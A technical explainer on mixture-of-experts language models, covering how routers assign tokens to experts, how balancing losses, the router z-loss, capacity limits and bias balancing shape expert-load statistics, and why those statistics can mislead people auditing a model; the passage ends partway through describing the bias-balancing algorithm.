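# How load-balancing training distorts the reading of expert-load statistics in mixture-of-experts models

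## Experts, routers and the load statistics that auditors read

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of input passes through only a few of them. In a language model, the pieces of input are tokens (words or fragments of words), the experts are feed-forward networks, and a small layer called the router picks the experts for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. It also makes it possible to list which experts each token in a text went to. People who examine models, here called auditors, count these assignments, hoping to learn how a model divides up its work.

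Suppose an auditor runs a large corpus through a model with 64 experts in a layer and finds that each expert receives about 1/64 of the assignments, or 1.6 per cent. Developers almost always train such models with some mechanism that pushes the counts toward equality, so the even split may reflect only that mechanism. Without it, an even split might suggest that the experts are interchangeable, since a layer with one expert for code and another for French would be expected to have less even counts. To work out what the auditor can still infer, we first need to establish exactly what the counts measure.

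### What happens to one token

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open language model with 64 experts in each layer. Only 8 of them process each token, so 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters are active at a time.

When a token reaches such a layer it is a hidden state, a vector $u_t$ that encodes the token in its context. The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert and takes the dot product $z_{i,t} = u_t \cdot e_i$, which gives one raw score per expert. A softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

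$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(z_{i,t})}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(z_{j,t})}$$

Some models instead use a sigmoid, which maps each expert's score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts' scores. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose the sigmoid in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* because it performed better than the softmax in their baseline runs.

Next comes top-k routing. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a set $S_t$, and skips the rest entirely, which is where the saving in computation comes from. Each chosen expert processes the same hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $g_{i,t}$, on top of the hidden state itself:

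$$y_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} g_{i,t}\, \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t)$$

If a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and k = 2, only the first two experts run. In OLMoE their weights would be 0.50 and 0.30. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common convention and rescales the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375.

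Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, used them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. A shared expert's load is always 100 per cent, so it does not belong in a load table. An auditor should still check whether a model has any, because the common work they do does not appear in the routed experts' load counts.

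A layer has E routed experts and chooses k of them per token. Over a corpus of T tokens, expert i receives $L_i$ of the Tk assignments, so its share is $f_i = L_i/(Tk)$. The mean router probability $P_i$ is the average of $p_{i,t}$, the router's probability for expert i on token t, over all T tokens, including those that did not choose expert i. With a sigmoid router, $p_{i,t}$ is the expert's score divided by the sum of that token's scores. Both $f_i$ and $P_i$ sum to one across experts.

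An expert that receives 1/64 of the assignments processes one token in eight when k = 8, because each token is assigned to eight experts. Papers also scale $f_i$ differently. Dai and colleagues multiply it by E, so that an even load equals 1. The even share varies between models too. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists 256 experts with 8 chosen per token for DeepSeek-V3, 384 with 8 for Kimi K2 and 128 with 4 for gpt-oss-120b, so their even shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.78 per cent.

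$P_i$ and $f_i$ can also differ greatly. If a router gives every token a probability of 0.51 for the first of two experts and 0.49 for the second, and k = 1, the first expert receives all of the tokens even though the mean probabilities are almost equal.

### Why developers balance load

Without load balancing, routers tend to fall into routing collapse, in which a few experts receive nearly all the tokens. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017), which introduced the sparsely-gated layer, describes the process as self-reinforcing. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on gets more training and improves, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more tokens. An expert outside the top k for a token learns nothing from that token.

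Shazeer and colleagues tested balancing penalties in a layer with 256 experts and k = 4. Without any penalty, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, or about 28 per cent of all tokens, and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 39.8. In all five settings with at least one penalty switched on, perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7, although the busiest expert's load ranged from 1.07 to 1.47 times the average. So in those models the gain came from avoiding collapse, and making the load more even after that did not visibly improve prediction.

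OLMoE shows the same failure in a modern model. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version without a balancing loss, a term in the training objective that penalises uneven use of experts. The first mixture-of-experts layer initially sent all its tokens to one expert and later began to use a second. The other experts stayed almost unused but still took up memory, and the model predicted text worse than the version trained with the loss.

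Neglected experts can be slow to recover even when the popular ones are overloaded, because a softmax probability near zero barely responds to the training signal, even a favourable one. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows this mathematically for idealised training. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, its probability p grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. The time it needs to climb back to a fixed threshold therefore grows roughly as 1/p, so an expert that has sunk to 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as long as one at 1 per cent. With more experts the recovery time can be much shorter, growing only with the logarithm of 1/p, but this depends on how the competing experts perform. Developers would rather not risk a slow recovery in the middle of an expensive run.

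The other reason for balancing is hardware. Large models use expert parallelism, which places the experts on different devices because one device cannot hold them all. At each layer, the system sends every token's hidden state to the devices that hold its chosen experts, then returns the results. The next layer cannot start until the slowest device has finished. If four experts on four devices share 1,000 assignments evenly, the layer takes as long as one device needs to process 250. If one expert gets 400, the layer takes as long as its device needs to process 400, and the other three devices are idle for part of that time.

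These two reasons for balancing require different degrees of evenness. Preventing collapse requires only that every expert receive enough tokens to keep training. Using hardware efficiently requires a more even load, but across devices rather than experts. Dai and colleagues point out that when several experts share a device, only the devices' totals have to match. Neither reason requires every expert to receive exactly 1/E of the assignments, but developers often push the counts toward that share anyway. They use either a balancing loss or bias balancing, which adds an adjustable number to each expert's score at selection.

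### The usual statistics on one example

If a layer's four experts receive 400, 300, 200 and 100 of its 1,000 assignments, their shares $f_i$ are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the mean load is 250.

*Load entropy*, $-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$, measures how evenly the assignments spread over experts. Here it is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.85 bits, out of a maximum of $\log_2 E$, or 2 bits for four experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports it together with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 in this example and would be 0 if all experts received equal shares.

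The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. Here the loads differ from the mean of 250 by 150, 50, −50 and −150, so the standard deviation is 111.8 and the coefficient of variation is 0.45.

*MaxVio* (maximal violation), introduced by Wang and colleagues, is the busiest expert's load minus the mean load, divided by the mean load. Here it is (400 − 250)/250 = 0.60, so the busiest expert carries 60 per cent more than the mean load. Since an expert can receive each token at most once, MaxVio cannot exceed E/k − 1.

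Papers use *expert utilisation* in two senses. In the hardware sense, it is the mean load divided by the busiest expert's load. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) uses it this way, under the simplifying assumptions that experts are equally fast and placement is ideal. In the example, this gives 250/400 = 0.625, so 37.5 per cent of the capacity is idle. In the other sense, utilisation is the fraction of experts that do appreciable work. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, count an expert as dead when its load falls below 1 per cent of its fair share, and as under-trained below 25 per cent. The least-loaded expert in the example has 40 per cent of its fair share, so it is neither.

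Hou and Yurtsever adopted those thresholds because MaxVio tracks only the busiest expert and can miss starvation at the other end. A second set of loads, 40, 40, 20 and 0 per cent, makes the problem plain:

| Statistic | Formula | 40/30/20/10 | 40/40/20/0 | Even load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load entropy (bits) | $-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$ | 1.85 | 1.52 | 2 |
| Coefficient of variation | $\sqrt{E\sum_i f_i^2 - 1}$ | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0 |
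| MaxVio | $E \max_i f_i - 1$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Utilisation, mean over busiest | $1/(E \max_i f_i)$ | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Experts not dead | share with $f_i \geq 0.01/E$ | 100% | 75% | 100% |

One expert has died, and neither MaxVio nor the hardware form of utilisation has moved.

The formulas in the table use only E and the shares $f_i$. An auditor who reports high entropy, a low coefficient of variation and a MaxVio near zero has therefore reported one fact, that the load is nearly even, and the agreement among the statistics adds no confirmation. Hardware utilisation is 1/(1 + MaxVio), so each of these two determines the other.

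The load statistics also don't depend on which tokens went to which expert. Randomly shuffling the assignments behind the 40/30/20/10 split among the tokens, while keeping each expert's total fixed, removes any link between a token's content and its expert but leaves every number in the table unchanged. As Dai and colleagues note, there are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts out of 64. A load table reduces all of these combinations to 64 shares, which loses a lot of information. Detecting a link with content requires token labels as well as counts. Routing mutual information, which measures how much the chosen expert reveals about a token's domain, uses both.

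Even as measures of balance, these statistics depend on which data and layers they cover. Wang and colleagues compute MaxVio both over a whole validation set and over single training batches. The first reflects long-run use of the experts, while the second is closer to the load the hardware handles. Alongside per-layer figures, He and colleagues report a global coefficient of variation that pools each expert's selections across all layers. Pooling can hide imbalance within layers, because expert 1 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 1 in the next. For example, loads of 40/30/20/10 per cent in one layer and 10/20/30/40 in another pool to 25 per cent each.

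Load statistics also vary with when in training they are measured. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) reports that the coefficient of variation in a small baseline model with six routed experts was 1.8 per cent at step 3,780, 6.5 per cent at step 7,020 and 0.9 per cent at step 16,000. An auditor with only the last checkpoint would miss the spike.

Finally, counts leave out the weights $g_{i,t}$. An expert that receives few tokens with large weights can have a larger share of the total weight, called its gate mass, than of the counts. Shazeer and colleagues found that gate mass and load were each more even across experts when the training penalty targeted them directly. A penalty on gate mass alone left coefficients of variation of 0.06 for gate mass and 0.17 for load, while a penalty on load alone left 0.22 for gate mass and 0.04 for load.

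### Even load and specialisation

Routing specialisation means that different kinds of token go to different experts. Functional specialisation means that the experts compute different things, so that removing one or swapping it for another has a distinctive effect on the model's output.

Overall load does not measure how concentrated the routing is for each input or whether experts specialise usefully. Xu and colleagues observe that individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the aggregate load stays balanced. Li similarly notes that a low coefficient of variation in expert load helps throughput but does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation.

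An experiment by He and colleagues shows that a more even load does not necessarily mean better routing. They added random noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model with 128 experts per layer and 8 chosen for each token. More noise generally made the load more even, but it also sent tokens to experts that suited them less well, and uncontrolled noise often lowered accuracy. The experts' parameters did not change, so the model kept whatever functional specialisation it had, and the load statistics improved because the routing was more random.

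Balancing the load throughout training can change how the experts divide the work, as well as how evenly they are used. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tests this by fitting mixtures to data generated by a known mixture of simple linear experts. Without a balancing penalty, the effective number of experts in use was 6.09 when the true mixture was uniform and 3.82 when it was skewed, almost exactly the true values. Surplus experts could also be removed from these models without reducing accuracy. Strongly balanced models needed nearly all of their experts, because the penalty had spread the work over the spare ones. Linear experts are much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that balancing doesn't always affect only the load counts.

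For language models, the evidence on whether load balancing prevents specialisation is mixed, sometimes within a single paper. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that forcing roughly equal use could keep experts from specialising in particular domains, which may be why earlier researchers found little specialisation. But they trained OLMoE with a balancing loss and report that its experts specialise by domain and vocabulary. So if the auditor finds that 64 experts each receive 1/64 of the load, it is unclear whether the even load reflects the training constraint, an absence of specialisation, or both.

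## Balancing losses and the router z-loss

Training minimises a balancing loss together with other terms, mainly the model's error in predicting text, so it will give up a little accuracy for a more even load. How even the load becomes depends on the formula and coefficient of the balancing loss. Developers have changed both since 2017, and an auditor can't recover either from a table of loads.

### From two penalties to one

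Shazeer and colleagues used two balancing penalties in 2017. The first is the squared coefficient of variation of the experts' gate mass within a batch, multiplied by a weight that they tuned by hand. Experts with equal gate mass can still receive different numbers of examples, so they added a second penalty on load.

The load penalty was harder to build. Training follows gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a parameter changes very slightly. A very slight change in the router scores usually leaves every token with the same experts, so the counts stay the same and provide no gradient. Shazeer and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to the scores before the router picked the top k. For each token and expert, they calculated the probability that the expert would make the top k if the noise on its score were redrawn. That probability varies smoothly with the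 scores, so adding it up over a batch gives a smooth estimate of the expert's load. The load penalty is the squared coefficient of variation of these estimates, multiplied by its own scaling coefficient.

In their experiments, raising both coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1.0 lowered the load's coefficient of variation from 0.11 to 0.05 and then to 0.02, with no visible effect on prediction. So if an auditor finds that one model's load is more even than another's, the only reason may be that the models were trained with different coefficients.

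Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, trained a translation model with more than 600 billion parameters and up to two experts per token. They wanted to minimise the mean square of the load shares, which is lowest when all the shares are equal. The counts again had no gradient, but their way around it was simpler. A squared share is the share multiplied by itself, so they kept one factor as the count and replaced the other with the mean router probability $P_i$, which does have a gradient:

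$$\ell_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{c_i}{S}\, P_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens in a group of S that go to expert i. GShard's pseudocode computes this loss after assigning every token's first choice and before assigning any second choices. The penalty therefore applies only to first choices, although an auditor's load table would normally include both.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, sent each token to a single expert and gave the loss the form that most later models use:

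$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

"Switch Transformers" tested weights for the balancing loss, α, from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training loss. Multiplying the sum in the balancing loss by the number of experts, E, makes it equal 1 when the load is even, regardless of E.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give the same formula for models that choose several experts per token, with $f_i$ as a share of all Tk assignments. They say it is still the dominant form for training large sparse models.

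Small differences between these formulas make published coefficients hard to compare. GShard's formula has 1/E where Switch's has E, so with 64 experts the same coefficient gives a penalty 4,096 times smaller in GShard. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* defines $f_i$ by dividing the counts by T instead of Tk, which multiplies the loss by k. With k = 8, its coefficient of 0.001 has roughly the effect of 0.008 under the Tk convention. That is close to the 0.01 that *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) adopts from OLMoE, although the raw coefficients differ tenfold. An auditor who finds a coefficient in a model's documentation also needs the formula to interpret it.

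### How the Switch loss acts on the router

The counts $f_i$ carry no gradient, so the loss can change the router only through the mean probabilities $P_i$. Its derivative with respect to $P_i$ is $\alpha E f_i$, so it pushes down each expert's mean probability in proportion to that expert's load.

With four experts, α = 0.01 and loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the pressures are 0.016, 0.012, 0.008 and 0.004. All four push the experts' probabilities down, but the probabilities add up to one and can't all fall, so the effect depends on which experts are under more pressure than the others.

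Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out what this means for the scores of a single token. The gradient on the token's score for expert j is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial z_{j,t}} = \frac{\alpha E}{T}\; p_{j,t}\left(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, p_{i,t}\right)$$

The sum in brackets is an average of the experts' loads, weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers the token's score for every expert whose load is above that average and raises it for every expert whose load is below.

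For a token whose probabilities are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the same as the batch means, the weighted average load is 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.285. Without the common factor αE/T, the gradients for the four experts are 0.040, 0.0045, −0.017 and −0.028. The scores for experts 1 and 2 go down and those for experts 3 and 4 go up, with the largest changes for the most and least loaded experts.

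The factor $p_{j,t}$ also means that the balancing loss gives an idle expert with a probability near zero almost no direct push back into use. The slow recovery that Xu and colleagues analysed therefore affects this loss as well as the main one. The balancing loss keeps experts in use much more easily than it revives idle ones.

When the load is exactly even, every $f_j$ equals 1/E, the bracket is zero for every token, and the loss has no effect on the router, however confident the router is about individual tokens. A router could send all the code to one expert and all the French to another, and the loss would not counteract this as long as every expert received the same number of tokens within the balancing scope. Qiu (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that widening this scope to the global batch greatly improved domain specialisation.

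The penalty is small compared with the main loss. In the example, $E\sum_i f_i P_i$ is 4 × 0.285 = 1.14, against 1.00 for an even load. Multiplied by α, the excess of 0.14 adds 0.0014 to the loss. The base-size models of Fedus and colleagues had a prediction loss of about 1.55 after 100,000 steps, roughly a thousand times as much. A penalty this small can probably even out the load because many tokens can be moved between experts with almost no increase in the main loss.

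### Why the loss value is a poor measure of load

Fedus and colleagues write that the loss encourages even routing because a uniform distribution minimises it. This is a fair description of where training tends to go, but it can be badly wrong as a guide to reading the loss value.

Suppose a router with four experts and k = 1 gives every token probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. Every token goes to expert 1, so the loads are 100, 0, 0 and 0 per cent. This is complete routing collapse, with MaxVio at its maximum of 3. But the loss, before multiplying by α, is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, which is lower than the 1.14 for the mild 40/30/20/10 imbalance.

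The loss multiplies two sets of shares together and equals exactly 1 if either set is uniform. A router that has collapsed onto one expert can therefore have a loss arbitrarily close to 1, provided its preference for that expert is slight enough.

The loss can fall below 1 when the load is uneven. Suppose a router assigns two experts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for 60 per cent of tokens, and 0.01 and 0.99 for the other 40 per cent. The loads are 60 and 40 per cent, but the mean probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69, because the router prefers the second expert by a much larger margin on the tokens it sends there. The loss is 0.92.

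| Load $f$ (%) | Mean probability $P$ (%) | MaxVio | $E\sum_i f_i P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | any | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40/30/20/10 | 35/30/20/15 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 28/24/24/24 | 3.00 | 1.12 |
| 60/40 | 31/69 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The loss still works in training because training follows its gradient. For the collapsed router, the gradient on expert 1's score is 0.28 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.20 per token, about five times the 0.040 in the milder case. The gradient therefore counteracts the collapse much more strongly, even though the loss is slightly lower. An auditor who has only a training log with a balancing loss near 1 knows very little about the load and should ask for the counts.

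Chen and colleagues argue that the loss, which uses counts from one small batch at a time, doesn't correspond to minimising any well-defined measure of imbalance over the whole training corpus. They propose replacing $f_i$ with an increasing function, preferably the logarithm, of a running average of the mean probabilities.

Their loss contains no counts, so it pushes less strongly against the kind of collapse in the example. With the logarithm and the same coefficient, the push on expert 1's score would be 0.031 instead of 0.20. Even so, loads in their pretraining runs were more even than with the Switch loss, with a lower Gini coefficient and a smaller gap between the busiest and least busy experts. Collapse caused by very small score differences may therefore be rare in practice, at least in models like theirs.

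### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

Balancing losses change the load gradually, by changing the router. Many models have also had a capacity limit, which caps the number of tokens an expert may process and takes effect at once. Fedus and colleagues needed one because their chips required the software to fix the size of every array in advance. They set the limit with a capacity factor:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens per batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

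If the router sends an expert more tokens than its capacity, the expert drops the excess. A dropped token skips the expert's computation, and its hidden state passes unchanged to the next layer through the residual connection.

Suppose a router with k = 1 sends 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens to four experts. With a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process 312 tokens, so the first expert drops 88. MaxVio is 0.60 for the router's choices but 0.37 for the tokens the experts processed. With a capacity factor of 1.0, the experts process 250, 250, 200 and 100 tokens, and MaxVio for processed tokens falls to 0.25, although the router's choices are the same. Before interpreting a load table from such a model, an auditor has to find out whether the software counted tokens before or after dropping.

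Dropping can also distort the link between a token's content and its expert. GShard's pseudocode goes through a group of tokens in order and keeps a running count for each expert, so once a popular expert is full, later tokens can't be sent to it. The system also sometimes skips a token's second-choice expert at random, more often when that expert's weight is small. Lepikhin and colleagues did this to save capacity, reasoning that an expert with a tiny weight hardly affects the output.

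The limit also affects training. An expert isn't trained on the tokens it drops, so once it is full, routing more tokens to it gives it no additional training. This weakens the feedback loop behind routing collapse, but it doesn't help the idle experts, because no expert processes the dropped tokens.

With a strong enough balancing loss the limit rarely comes into play, and Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 per cent of tokens dropped. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, measured what happens without the loss. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with the balancing loss switched on or off:

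| Capacity factor in training | Tokens dropped, loss on | Tokens dropped, loss off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| 1.25 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 4.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Switching off the balancing loss during fine-tuning raised the share of dropped tokens about tenfold at a capacity factor of 1.25. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, so the load apparently starts to drift soon after the loss is switched off. An auditor of a fine-tuned model should check whether the developers kept the balancing loss on during fine-tuning.

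The SuperGLUE scores in these runs all lay between 85.7 and 86.7, even when more than a tenth of the tokens were dropped. A model can therefore perform well even if its experts don't process every token the router sends them. In pretraining, more capacity helped a little. Raising the capacity factor from 1.0 to 1.25 with one expert per token improved the log perplexity by 0.011, about a tenth of the gain from tripling the size of a dense model.

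The capacity factor can also change after training. Zoph and colleagues trained their stability-test models at 1.25 and evaluated them at 2.0. A model run at a higher capacity factor than it was trained with will show a less even processed load across experts than it did during training, even though the router is unchanged.

Other researchers have gone further and made an even load a hard constraint. Zoph and colleagues cite work that treats assigning tokens to experts as an assignment problem and drops the balancing loss. If every expert must receive the same number of tokens, an auditor learns nothing by measuring the counts.

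### Losses that depend only on aggregate routing

A balancing loss is computed only from router scores, probabilities and counts. Yoon and colleagues call a balancing method *aggregate* if its value and gradient depend only on such router-side quantities, and not on the experts' outputs or on how well the model would have predicted the next token with other experts. They show that the Switch loss is aggregate because its gradient contains only $f$ and the token's own probabilities. They note that the same is true of both of the 2017 penalties, the GShard loss, losses that balance load across devices, and bias balancing.

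Replacing all 64 experts in a layer with identical copies of one network would not change the balancing loss, given the same hidden states and router. A low balancing loss therefore can't be evidence either that experts differ or that they are similar.

The main training loss depends on the experts' outputs, but only for the experts that ran. If the router picks 8 experts out of 128, the gradient can adjust the weights among those 8, but it carries no information about whether any of the other 120 would have done better. Balancing helps by making the router try more experts over a whole batch, but it doesn't show which experts would have suited a particular token.

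Yoon and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained models. Using tokens from correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, they compared the router's choice of 8 experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of 8. They sampled the alternatives by adding noise to the scores of the 32 top-ranked experts, and judged each set by the probability the model gave the actual next token.

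For 79 per cent of tokens, the alternatives gave the right token an average probability above 90 per cent, and the choice of experts hardly mattered. For the hardest 7 per cent, where that average was at most 50 per cent, the router's choice gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent, while the best of the 33 sets gave it 61 per cent. The router's choice was the best set only 0.8 per cent of the time. On the hardest tokens, the gap was 12 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B, 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 21 in OLMoE.

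These gaps probably overstate how bad the routing is. The best of 33 sets, picked with hindsight, will look good even if no router could have identified it in advance. Yoon and colleagues warn that some of the correct tokens may have been lucky samples. Every alternative is also a noisy variation on the router's own choice, so the router's choice may tend to rank near the middle. It was among the ten best sets on 37 per cent of the hardest tokens, slightly more often than the 30 per cent expected by chance.

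Some evidence suggests, however, that part of the gap is real. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, to prefer expert sets that predicted better. This slightly raised success rates on competition mathematics in two models. They present this as a check that the router can learn to choose better routes. This matters to an auditor because a model can have a perfectly even load and still send its hardest tokens to the wrong experts.

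*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* similarly distinguishes allocating tokens evenly from having competent experts. Its training method gives more weight to prediction errors on tokens whose experts are doing badly. Both this method and the baseline used the usual balancing loss with the same coefficient. With the new method, forcing tokens onto middle-ranked experts did 4.3 per cent less damage and losses varied less between experts, so the balancing loss had left room for the experts to improve.

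In a practitioners' report, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case. They trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 routed experts per layer and k = 8, using bias balancing, which also balances load in aggregate. In the lower layers, the routed experts' weights shrank to about a tenth the size of those in healthy layers. The training loss kept falling and the load statistics eventually looked healthy, yet when the team disabled every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality barely changed.

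A training signal about the experts' output helped. For the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps, Jin and colleagues made an early layer predict the next token by itself, alongside the normal training. In the 180-billion-parameter model, this prevented the collapse and raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 2.8 points. Load balance improved as well, though the new loss term didn't include load.

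### The router z-loss

The router z-loss is easily mistaken for a second balancing loss because training recipes often list the two together. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* introduces both as a way "to prevent expert collapse", but then describes the z-loss more narrowly, as a penalty on large scores that stabilises training.

Zoph and colleagues introduced the router z-loss to deal with rounding errors. For each token it takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated router scores, squares it, and averages over tokens:

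$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{E} \exp(z_{i,t})\right)^2$$

Large models do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding error grows with the size of the number. The error is at most about 0.016 between 2 and 4, but can reach 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. The softmax magnifies such errors because it exponentiates the scores. In an example from Zoph and colleagues, ten scores are 128 and one is 128.5. Bfloat16 rounds the 128.5 down to 128, which lowers its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. Keeping scores small reduces the rounding error.

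Zoph and colleagues tested the z-loss on a 32-expert model that was large enough to be unstable. Without the z-loss, four of six training runs were stable. With it, all three runs were stable and quality was slightly better. If the true rate were still two in three, all three runs would be stable about 30 per cent of the time. But Muennighoff and colleagues later found that adding the z-loss to OLMoE also reduced spikes in the training loss and improved results, though it slowed training by about 2 per cent. Both teams used a coefficient of 0.001.

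The z-loss is not a balancing loss, because it has no term for how many tokens an expert receives. It is computed separately for each token, and swapping a token's scores among the experts leaves it unchanged. A router that sends every token to expert 1 can therefore have the same z-loss as one that spreads them evenly.

The router z-loss doesn't depend only on the routing probabilities. Kim (2026) shows this in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* by adding the same constant to all of a token's scores. The softmax probabilities don't change, but the logarithm in the z-loss shifts by that constant. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and a z-loss of 2.44² = 5.95. Subtracting 2.44 from every score brings the z-loss to zero without changing the probabilities or the chosen experts.

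The z-loss can still flatten the probabilities as a side effect. Kim derives its gradient, which for the usual version with coefficient λ is

$$2\lambda \left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{E} \exp(z_{i,t})\right) p_{j,t}$$

for the token's score for expert j. When the logarithm is positive, training lowers all the scores, and it lowers the highest one most. In the example the gradients are 3.14, 1.16, 0.42 and 0.16 times λ, so the gap between the first and second expert shrinks. A router that could easily lower all its scores together would not need to flatten them. If its scores always averaged zero, however, the logarithm could not fall below log E, and it would reach that value only when all the scores were equal. Flattening would then be the only way to reduce the penalty.

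When the logarithm is negative, the effect reverses. Training raises the highest score most, and the gaps between the experts widen.

Flatter router probabilities can lower the Switch loss without changing where tokens go. If a router's scores move closer together but keep their order, each token still goes to the same experts and $f$ stays the same. But $P$ becomes closer to uniform, so the Switch loss approaches 1 whatever the load is. An auditor comparing logged balancing losses should therefore check whether both models used the same z-loss.

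That comparison can mislead because, as Kim notes, software can average the router z-loss in different ways, so the same stated coefficient may be stronger in one model than in another.

### Gate mass and last-layer collapse

Li, Jin and colleagues argue in a 2026 practitioners' report that many people mistake the z-loss for a balancing tool, and that large coefficients can do serious harm. They trained models with about 50 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 512 experts per layer. They report that a z-loss with a large coefficient caused a catastrophic collapse of the experts in the last layer, but accidentally helped the first layers, where the experts had the opposite problem of being too similar.

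Token counts did not show the last-layer collapse. Li and colleagues found it by applying the MaxVio formula to gate mass. For example, a layer might route 1,000 tokens among four experts with k = 2. Half the tokens go to experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half go to experts 3 and 4, with weights of 0.5 each. Every expert receives 500 tokens, so MaxVio on token counts is zero. But the gate masses are 450, 50, 250 and 250, so MaxVio on gate mass is 450/250 − 1 = 0.80. Expert 2 processes as many tokens as the others but contributes very little to the layer's output.

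If each token's weights add up to one, MaxVio on gate mass can reach k − 1 while the counts are perfectly even. With k = 8, this maximum is 7, which means one expert has eight times the average gate mass. With k = 1, the single weight is always one, so the two measures agree. The gate-mass imbalance that counts can miss therefore grows with the number of experts per token, and most current models use several.

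The idea behind the measure dates to 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues penalised uneven gate mass and reported it separately from load, although Li and colleagues present the measure as new. GShard and Switch combined the two penalties into one loss based on counts and mean probabilities. The mean probability $P_i$ cannot replace gate mass because it also includes tokens that were never routed to expert i. Later work mostly monitored the counts.

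The z-loss finding concerns large coefficients and comes from one family of unusually sparse models. It doesn't contradict the benefits that Zoph and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues found with a coefficient of 0.001 in models with 32 and 64 experts. Li and colleagues expect the finding to hold for larger models that are similarly sparse.

Gate mass is easy to add to a load table because the router already computes the weights, but it still describes only the router's behavior. An expert with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its output is close to zero, as with the shrunken experts that Jin and colleagues found. Both versions of MaxVio could then be near zero, and the auditor would have to measure the experts' outputs or switch the experts off to detect the problem.

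## Bias balancing without an auxiliary loss

The gradients from a balancing loss can conflict with the gradients that improve prediction. Wang and colleagues designed bias balancing to avoid that conflict by adjusting only the selection of experts and leaving the training objective unchanged. Developers of several large models have adopted it. Unlike a balancing loss, it gives an auditor a separate record of the correction applied to each expert.

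### The algorithm

Each expert i has a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. Every training batch then goes through four steps:

1. The router computes its usual score $s_{i,t}$ for each expert and token. The layer adds $b_i$ to the score and picks the k experts with the highest totals, $s_{i,t} + b_i$.
2. The layer combines the chosen experts' outputs using the original scores, without the biases. Training updates the model as usual and treats the biases as constants.
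3. The software counts the tokens $c_i$ that went to each expert and subtracts this from the mean load: $e_i = \bar{c} - c_i$.
4. Each bias moves by a fixed step u, up if the expert had too few tokens and down if it had too many:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(e_i)$$

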